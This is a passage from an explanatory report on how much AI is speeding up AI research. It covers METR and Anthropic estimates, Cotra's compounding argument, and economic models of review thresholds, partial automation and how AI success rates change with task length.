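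In the test behind the 52-fold figure, Claude starts with code that trains a small AI model and tries to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. This is strong evidence that Claude is better than people at this kind of task, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, because the test code has a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already optimised the code in a frontier training run.

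Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had no such score to improve, did much worse.

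Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because no engineer would have spent that long on them.

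### From eight times the code to faster research

Writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, because researchers also spend time thinking, discussing and interpreting results. In July 2026, Kwa, who had introduced the time horizon with colleagues at METR, estimated what the extra code implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total output. The simplest version of the calculation is

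researcher uplift = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be about 3.2.

The formula assumes that coding still takes up half of people's time. They might now spend less time on it because it is quicker, or more because it is more productive. Kwa found that this makes little difference to the estimated uplift. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would shift time away from coding. To produce eight times the code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace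 other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and would need to write only about four times as much code per hour to reach the same output. The estimated uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

A bigger problem is that the new code may be less valuable than the old. AI tends to speed up routine code more than code where mistakes are serious, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a factor of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write barely useful programs because they are now so easy to write. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

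Research speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed rises with the 0.55 power of researcher uplift if compute is unchanged. An uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. Capability speeds up by even less than research, because it also depends on the size of training runs, which AI researchers cannot increase by working faster.

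Kwa's result is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's 80%, but the two are only loosely comparable. Kwa estimated the speed of research in the second quarter of 2026, while METR measured progress in capability up to October, by which time Anthropic had stronger models. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

### What the staff report

Employees' own estimates of their uplift are much higher. In the March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about fourfold. By October, the average for the most capable internal model was about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

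A fourfold uplift is a more demanding claim than people may realise. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines it using a hypothetical Anthropic that has no AI, but where every technical employee can do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The uplift is fourfold if Anthropic would be indifferent between that and its present situation. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that point. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift would make research about 2.1 times as fast, and a twelvefold uplift nearly four times as fast.

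Respondents may be reporting how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI, which tend to be the tasks it does best. In a survey described by METR (2026), mostly of people outside Anthropic, technical workers reported a median speedup of three times from AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Anthropic's surveys have also had more specific flaws. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion. Weak surveys don't always exaggerate AI's effect, since Anthropic used this one to show that AI was not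 yet very capable.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic plans to have stricter security and monitoring by that point. In the spring, it said the speed-up with Claude Mythos Preview was well short of a doubling.

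Anthropic's August risk report put the gain in research speed from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

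Anthropic's position changed in the autumn. In early November, it warned in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on current progress and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic and METR now broadly agree about the pace, but they rely on much of the same unpublished data.

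### Cotra's extrapolation

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Better algorithms and more training compute both raise capability. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so any speedup in progress must come from algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to supply 60 points of progress and compute 40. If the total doubles to 200 and compute still supplies 40, algorithms must supply 160, which is 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses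 up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the work has to speed up even more, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra calls this very uncertain but notes that it fits the twelvefold uplift in the staff polls. Small changes in the starting figure change the result a lot, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If AI made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms would have to supply 90 points instead of 60, and the squared uplift would be about 2.3. The speed-ups METR cannot rule out are therefore compatible with uplifts from modest to enormous.

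Cotra then considers what happens if the speed-up compounds, with better AI making researchers faster and those researchers then building better AI. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Rodriguez describes one such path, on which progress that used to take two years takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. The table compares this path with two slower ones, starting from October 2026. Each column shows how many months it takes to make another two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

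| What happens to the pace | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles each time | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | About 11 months |
| It rises by the same amount each time | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | About 23 months |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |

### Does the speed-up compound?

METR's data show that the pace roughly doubled once, but they can't show whether it will double again, because all three paths in the table have the same past. By April 2027, AECI should rise by about 29 points if the pace doubles again, but by only about 15 if it stays the same.

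Cotra's own argument gives a reason for doubt, since it implies that AI's uplift must keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. At that pace, ideas get used up twice as fast. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both used to triple every year. On those figures, for algorithms to improve ninefold a year, which is twice the old rate on a logarithmic scale, research effort must also grow ninefold a year. New staff and chips supply the old threefold growth, so AI must supply another factor of three each year. If researchers' work and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, AI's uplift to researchers must grow ninefold every year.

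Staff reported that their uplift had doubled in a few months. If the doubling took four months, uplift was growing eightfold a year, roughly enough to sustain the faster pace of progress but not to double it again. The polls are too unreliable to establish whether uplift is growing fast enough, and the growth required would be lower if the return to research were higher. But progress would not compound if uplift stopped growing, even if it had reached twelvefold.

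Tom Davidson, whose estimates of the return to research appeared earlier, separates the question of when AI will automate research from that of whether progress will then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer than expected, but only moderate evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links:

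- More capable AI adds to research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large increase in labour.
- More labour adds to total research effort. Growth in compute did not speed up, yet progress roughly doubled in pace, which counts against the view that a shortage of experiments blocks any gain from extra labour. The shortage could still become severe later.
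- More research effort makes AI more capable. Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger than before, because some of the recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

The first two links together determine whether an ECI point adds the roughly 15% to research effort that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, the evidence for both links weakens, because something other than AI labour would have caused much of the speed-up. But Davidson points out that the third link would then have to be stronger, because the same effort produced more progress.

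METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic's stock of chips is still growing, so its recent record cannot show how the feedback loop would behave with a fixed stock. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never led to self-sustaining acceleration.

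## What is the difference between AI doing 60% and 95% of a task?

The effect of a rise from 60% to 95% depends on whether the figure is a task share (how much of each task AI does) or a success rate (what fraction of whole tasks it gets right).

### When AI does part of every task

If AI's part of a job takes no human time, a person's output per hour rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − task share)

For a job that takes ten hours without AI, this gives:

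| Task share | Human time per job | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 1× |
| 60% | 4 hours | 2.5× |
| 90% | 1 hour | 10× |
| 95% | 30 minutes | 20× |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 100× |

When AI does 60% of a ten-hour job, it saves six hours and multiplies the worker's output per hour by 2.5. Going from 60% to 95% saves only another three and a half hours but multiplies output per hour by a further eight, because output doubles whenever the remaining human work halves, even if only a few minutes are left.

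A firm with a fixed amount of work will care mostly about the hours saved. If it does 100 of these jobs a month, it needs 1,000 hours of labour without AI, 400 if AI does 60% of the work, and 50 if AI does 95%. To keep all its staff busy, it would need 2.5 times as much work at 60% and 20 times as much at 95%. Lower prices might bring in 2.5 times the business in some trades, but twentyfold growth seems much less likely.

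Small overheads matter more as AI does more of a task. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours without AI, and using AI adds half an hour of writing instructions and reading the output. If AI does 60% of the work, this overhead raises human time from 4 hours to 4.5 and reduces the gain in output from 2.5-fold to 2.2-fold. If AI does 95%, the same overhead doubles human time from 30 minutes to an hour and reduces the gain from 20-fold to tenfold.

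### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a job has ten steps, AI attempts all of them, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the job is the success rate on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate on each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising an AI system's success rate on each step from 60% to 95% makes it about a hundred times as likely to finish the job. Its chance of finishing rises from about 0.6% to about 60%.

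Real jobs are usually easier to finish than this. An agent that notices and fixes half of its own mistakes raises its success rate per step from 60% to 80%, and its chance of finishing all ten steps from 0.6% to 11%. Mistakes may also share a cause, such as a misunderstood instruction. In the extreme case, where all ten steps succeed or fail together, a 60% system finishes the job 60% of the time.

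A firm can also choose where people check the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that lets AI run through several steps and has a person check only the final output. If the output is wrong, AI tries the whole chain again. The expected human time is the time needed for one attempt, including instructions and checking, divided by the chance that every step succeeds. Their example has three steps, with times that can be read as minutes:

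| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with checking | AI success rate | Expected time using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, steps 1 and 2 are faster by hand and step 3 is faster with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three and a person checks only the result of step 3, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm hands over step 2 even though AI fails at it 70% of the time, because stopping to do that step by hand would take more time than the extra failures do.

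The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the steps alternate, the cheapest plan is to do everything by hand. If the two that AI does fairly well come one after the other, the cheapest plan is for AI to do both and a person to check them once, so half of the steps are automated.

As AI improves, the fastest plan can change abruptly. Demirer and colleagues give an example with an easy step and a hard one, in which the firm begins to chain the two when AI's success rate on the easy step passes about 92%. At that point, both plans take about 10.3 minutes. One more percentage point of success on the easy step saves about 0.05 minutes just below this threshold, while just above it the same improvement, along with the matching gain on the hard step, saves about 1.3 minutes.

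These results depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that checking the final output reveals mistakes from earlier steps without taking any longer, but a wrong figure that AI fetched at the start can easily go unnoticed in a polished report. The second is that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. METR's tests of GPT-5 suggest otherwise, since the model failed some tasks on every run.

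There is some evidence that firms do chain steps. Demirer and colleagues combined data on which tasks people give to Claude with descriptions of the order in which people do them. The steps done by AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict. A step was also more likely to go to AI than similar steps in other workflows if AI did the steps next to it. These findings fit their model, but they do not show that firms chain steps to reduce checking.

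### When does checking stop paying?

Consider a task that takes a person 60 minutes, or 15 minutes to check if AI has done it. Suppose for now that checking catches every error and that the person then redoes the task from scratch. If p is AI's success rate, the expected human time is

15 + (1 − p) × 60

A task that takes an hour by hand takes 39 minutes when AI does 60% of it and 18 minutes when AI does 95%. Below 25%, using AI takes longer than doing the task by hand. Even at 100%, the person spends 15 minutes checking the work, so output per hour can't rise more than fourfold while someone reviews everything.

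The alternative is to use AI's work unchecked and accept the errors. If an uncaught error costs as much as L minutes of work, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. Review is worthwhile as long as

(1 − p) × (L − 60) > 15

The review threshold is the success rate at which the two sides are equal. If the loss from an error is equivalent to 300 minutes, review stops being worthwhile when fewer than 15 in 240 results are wrong, a success rate above 93.75%. If the loss is 3,000 minutes, the threshold is about 99.5%. The table shows the 300-minute case, with time and losses in minutes.

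| Success rate | Cost with review | Cost without review | Human time in the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39 | 120 | 39 |
| 90% | 21 | 30 | 21 |
| 93.75% | 18.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 or 0 |
| 95% | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| 99% | 15.6 | 3 | 0 |

The two options cost the same at the threshold, so total cost does not jump there, but the time people spend on the task drops from almost 19 minutes to zero. Each further percentage point of improvement also becomes more valuable, saving 3 minutes instead of the 0.6 minutes it saved below the threshold.

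The drop to zero leaves out any human work needed to fix errors later. If the 300 minutes counted for each error are all staff time, people still spend an average of 18.75 minutes per task just above the threshold, but on complaints and corrections instead of checks. Total human time then falls smoothly. It drops suddenly only to the extent that errors cause losses other than staff time, such as refunds or lost customers.

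OpenAI applied the same formula to measured times. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared AI's work with human experts' work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes, and assessing a result took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. GPT-5 produced results 90 times faster than the experts. But graders preferred its work only 39% of the time, and if an expert checks everything and redoes the other 61%, the work gets done 1.12 times as fast as it would without AI.

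At a 95% success rate, the same formula gives a threefold speed-up. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that review would limit GPT-5 to about 3.6-fold even if every result were usable. The 1.12 figure is probably too pessimistic, because a result can lose to an expert's version and still be useful. Other experts rated about 29% of the losing results bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, the speed-up would be about 2.2-fold. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

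### When checks miss errors

People who check AI's work also miss some errors. Suppose the 15-minute check catches only 80% of errors and, for simplicity, that a person doing the task by hand makes none. The table gives the total time in minutes, compared with 60 by hand.

| Success rate | Perfect check | 80% check, errors cost 300 | 80% check, errors cost 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39 | 58 | 274 |
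| 95% | 18 | 20 | 47 |

When errors waste a moderate amount of time, AI at 60% saves almost no time, while AI at 95% cuts the total time by two thirds. When errors waste a lot of time, AI at 60% is much worse than no AI, while AI at 95% is somewhat better. The review threshold falls slightly, from 93.75% to about 92% in the 300-minute case, because an imperfect check saves less time.

A study of management consultants shows how missed errors can offset the time AI saves. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. By Lijo's account, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

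People can also choose how long to check. In Lijo's model, the chance of still missing an error shrinks exponentially with checking time, so the first few minutes are the most useful. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if it gets through. The best checking time is then about 19 minutes if 40% of the AI's drafts are wrong, 9 minutes if 5% are, and less than a minute if 1% are. The best checking time reaches zero at an error rate of about 0.85%.

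Human time therefore falls gradually in this model, whereas it dropped all at once with the fixed 15-minute check. Whether the change is sudden depends partly on whether a shorter check is useful. A quick look may catch a badly formatted table, but a reviewer may have to read an entire contract to find a missing clause. Lijo's model also implies that, until checking stops, better AI makes work faster but not more accurate, because people check less as the AI makes fewer errors.

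Lijo tested some of this with AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs written by Claude Haiku 5.5, into which Lijo had inserted errors. The reviewer could look up any of nine figures. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each uncaught error as ten hours lost, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. In 96% of reviews, it checked either nothing or everything. When told that 2% of briefs were wrong, it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. The threshold was sharp, but Lijo tested only one model and told it both the time losses and the error rate, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave.

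The reviewer also did badly when it was given the wrong error rate. In another test, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure afterwards. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no errors got through.

A firm therefore needs good evidence of AI's success rate before it stops checking the work. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 93.75%, it would have to check about 47 results in a row without finding an error. To be equally confident that the rate is above 99.5%, it would have to check nearly 600, which would take almost 150 hours at 15 minutes each. The results also have to come from the same kind of task, so a high benchmark score can't replace these checks.

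The evidence also goes out of date. In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that people will always have to evaluate AI and handle exceptions, because models, tasks and standards keep changing. They estimate that this work will take up 5–7% of all labour in the long run, but they assume that only people can do it. If AI could do much of the evaluation, the human share could be far smaller.

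### Shared errors and liability

The average error rate does not show whether errors arrive one at a time or all together. Suppose a firm uses AI for 1,000 tasks a month without review, at a 95% success rate. If errors are independent, it can expect about 36 to 64 errors in most months. If they all come from a shared cause, such as a faulty software update, it might have no errors for 19 months and then 1,000 in the twentieth. The average is the same, but the bad month could bankrupt the firm. Errors with a shared cause are a reason to keep checking above the threshold, and checking a few results each month would be enough to reveal them.

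Rare catastrophic errors can raise the review threshold a great deal. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and their speed-up calculations leave out the damage from such mistakes. Suppose 97 of every 100 errors cause a loss of 100 minutes each, and the other three cause a loss of 100,000 minutes each. The average loss is then about 3,100 minutes, which raises the review threshold to 99.5%.

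Liability determines how much of the damage from an error falls on the firm that made it. If an error does 3,000 minutes' worth of damage and the firm bears only 300, it will stop reviewing at 93.75%, although stopping at 99.5% would minimise the combined loss to the firm and its customers. At 95%, dropping review saves the firm 3 minutes per task but does its customers an average of 135 minutes' worth of damage. Strict liability would remove this gap by making the firm bear all the damage. A rule that a qualified person must approve every result would keep human time at 15 minutes per task, however good AI became. Review time and the damage from errors vary so much between workplaces that firms using the same AI could cross their thresholds years apart.

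### Why the remaining work can become more valuable

Human work that AI can't yet do may become more valuable as AI improves. The reason comes from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer described in 1993 and which is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole result. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares such jobs to cooking, where following most of a recipe isn't enough.

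Suppose a project is worth $1,000 if done perfectly, and AI does one part and a person the other. If AI's part has a quality of 0.6, raising the quality of the person's part from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $60. If AI's part has a quality of 0.95, the same human improvement adds $95.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can spend the time AI saves them on their remaining tasks. Suppose a worker divides a day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each is the square root of the fraction of the day spent on it. Each task then has a quality of 0.71, and the job as a whole has a quality of 0.5, the product of the two. If AI takes over one task at a quality of 0.6, the worker can spend all day on the other and do it perfectly, which raises the quality of the job to 0.6. Using AI is worthwhile here even though it does its task worse than the worker did. If AI does its task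 at a quality of 0.95, the quality of the job rises to 0.95.

The worker adds less as AI learns the second task too. While AI can't do that task at all, the job is worth nothing without the worker. Once AI can do it at a quality of 0.6, AI alone achieves 0.57 on the whole job, and the worker adds 0.38. Once AI reaches 0.95 on both tasks, it achieves 0.90 alone, and the worker adds less than 0.05. A person's work can therefore keep gaining value while AI takes over everything else, then lose most of that value when AI becomes good at the last part.

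Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when this would improve the job and when it would just mean fewer workers. Gans's example is a lawyer whom AI frees from routine document review. If each case used to take nine hours of document review and one hour of strategy, the lawyer could now handle ten cases in the time one used to take, or two and a half cases with four hours of strategy each. If clients value the extra attention, the remaining 10% of the job can grow to fill much of the day.

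The effect on workers depends on demand, whether more time improves the result, and which tasks remain. Gans draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages and employment can move in opposite directions. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay may rise. If AI takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, and pay may fall. Gans expects human judgement to remain a bottleneck in medicine, management and professional services, and expects AI to replace clerical workers more directly.

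### Is partial automation permanent?

AI may also do only part of a task because the last few points of accuracy cost too much. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied computer vision (AI that interprets images) and argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than just a stage on the way to full automation.

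They assume that the time a person needs for a decision is proportional to the uncertainty involved, which is roughly what psychologists find when they time people making choices. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species, and AI narrows the list to five. Uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so AI has done ln(100) ÷ ln(500), or 74%, of the work.

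The data and compute needed rise quickly as accuracy increases. In one set of estimates for a simple yes-or-no image task, a small AI system saves 80% of the labour and a larger one saves 91%. The larger system needs four times as much data. It also needs about 100 times as much training compute, because the model is 20 times as big and trains for five times as many steps.

A simplified example shows why a firm might stop automating a task partway. Suppose the task costs the firm $100,000 a year in labour, and each halving of the work left to people doubles the cost of the AI system. All figures are in thousands of dollars a year.

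| Task share | Labour left | AI system | Total for one firm | Total per firm if ten share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 5 | 45 | 40.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 30 | 21 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| 95% | 5 | 40 | 45 | 9 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 80 | 82.5 | 10.5 |

A firm that builds its own system should stop at 80% or 90%. Going on to 95% would save $5,000 in labour and cost another $20,000. But if ten firms share one system, 95% is the cheapest of these options.

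Li and colleagues applied the full version of this calculation to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, using a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs. If every firm builds its own systems, only about 11% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. People keep the other 89% because few firms do enough of any one task to justify building a system for it.

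If the whole economy shares one system for each task, the result is almost the reverse, and full automation is cheapest for 95.8% of that pay. The case for permanent partial automation is therefore much stronger for custom systems than for general-purpose models, which a few companies train once and sell to everyone. But each firm using a general-purpose model may still have to pay for the last points of accuracy on its own documents, rules and customers.

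Partial automation can cover nearly all of a task. When firms in the same industry share a system and automate only part of a task, AI does an average of 93% of the visual work. By the formula for task share, that would make people about 15 times as productive at the task.

The survey was done in late 2023 and covers only visual tasks, though Li and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to language models. Their calculation also assumes that people only have to resolve the uncertainty AI leaves. If a person has to check every case to find the few that AI got wrong, as in the 60-minute example, partial automation saves less than they estimate, and firms have more reason to raise AI's success rate above the review threshold.

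## As models improve, does success jump on some tasks or rise gradually on all?

On written office work, AI's success rate has been rising gradually, by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on both short and long tasks. On automatically graded software tasks, success rises much faster, but within a narrower band of task lengths. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) named these two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a rising tide, success rises gradually on nearly all tasks at once. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes Mertens's description of it: "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step." In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, then does the same on longer tasks.

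### Sixty thousand ratings by experienced workers

Mertens and colleagues, most of them at MIT FutureTech, started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, leaving 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained cases of these tasks. In one five-minute case, the task is to prepare three restaurant bills for one table, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. In a week-long case, a training specialist has to design a nine-month programme for future supervisors at a factory.

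The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 cases. For each case, five models from a pool of 41 wrote answers of at most 700 words. The models in the pool were released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the work would take a person, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours. The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks and other signs of carelessness, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

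An answer scores 7 if it meets the minimum requirements and a manager could use it as delivered. An 8 means the answer is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Answers that score from 4 to 6 need edits. The study counts a score of 7 or more as a success, so it measures a success rate, not the share of tasks.

Across all models and cases, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the written part of those jobs). Tasks that were ten times longer had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower.

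The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks.

### A flat curve and a steep one

These results are easier to compare with METR's using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5. In the MIT data, the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) falls by 0.27 each time task length grows tenfold. When Mertens and colleagues ran the same analysis on METR's 2025 data, the drop was 1.08. In the table, both curves start at 60% on one-hour tasks.

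| Time a person needs | Success on the MIT slope | Success on the METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

METR's curve for a single model is even steeper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model succeeds 20% of the time on tasks five times as long as its 50% horizon, and 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. The horizon therefore has to grow 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, for success on a given task length to rise from 20% to 80%. That takes about 14 months at the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) reported for models since 2024, and almost seven years at the pace of the MIT study.

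### Why do the two tests disagree?

Some of METR's tasks take only seconds, unlike the MIT tasks, but this explains little of the gap between the slopes, because METR's slope is still 0.99 without the shortest tasks. Errors in the MIT workers' time estimates would also flatten the MIT curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. METR's researchers also had to guess the length of some tasks, and METR (2026) estimates that 80% of those guesses are within a factor of four of the truth. Errors in the workers' estimates may explain some of the flatness, but probably not most of it.

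Subject matter doesn't seem to be the cause either. In the MIT data, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.29, about the same as for other occupations. Programmers' tasks also give a flat curve when researchers pose them as written cases and people grade the answers, so the form of the test and the grading are more likely causes.

METR's agents write files and run code in steps that build on one another, and longer tasks have more of these steps. In the MIT study, a model writes one answer of up to 700 words whether the job takes a person five minutes or a week. For the week-long task, it describes a training programme but doesn't have to negotiate with the union, find mentors or handle problems that emerge later, such as the night shift being unable to attend. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained them.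 But this also suggests that the long tasks didn't require much more output than the short ones. In their mathematical model, the slope measures how quickly the number of dependent steps grows as tasks get longer, and in a single written answer that number may hardly grow at all.

Grading also differs, because a program marks METR's tasks as passed or failed, and one hidden bug can be enough to fail, while a person reading a plan may miss its flaws. If every rater were one point too generous, the true success rate would be 49.7% instead of 60%, but the slope would be almost unchanged at 0.26. Leniency would flatten the curve only if raters were more lenient on longer tasks. That is plausible, since flaws are harder to spot in a week's work than in a short task, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it happened.

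The choice of tasks probably matters too. GPT-5 removed cases that needed outside information or anything besides text, and METR's 2025 paper found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. The flat curve is therefore good evidence about self-contained writing and analysis, but weak evidence about projects that take a week of working with files, software and colleagues.

Length also matters for tasks other than METR's. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty from models' results on several benchmarks and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task.

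### How a gradual tide gives a fast doubling time

Mertens and colleagues report that the task length AI can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. The doubling is this fast mostly because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so it does not by itself indicate that success jumps suddenly on some tasks.

Suppose one model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and its successor on 70%. The odds of success rise from 1.5 to 2.33, which adds 0.44 to the log-odds. On the MIT slope of 0.27, tasks would have to be 10^(0.44 ÷ 0.27), or about 43, times longer for the new model's success rate to fall to 60%. Its "60% horizon" has therefore grown from one hour to about 43 hours, although it completes only ten more of every hundred one-hour tasks. On METR's slope of 1.08, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon only 2.6-fold.

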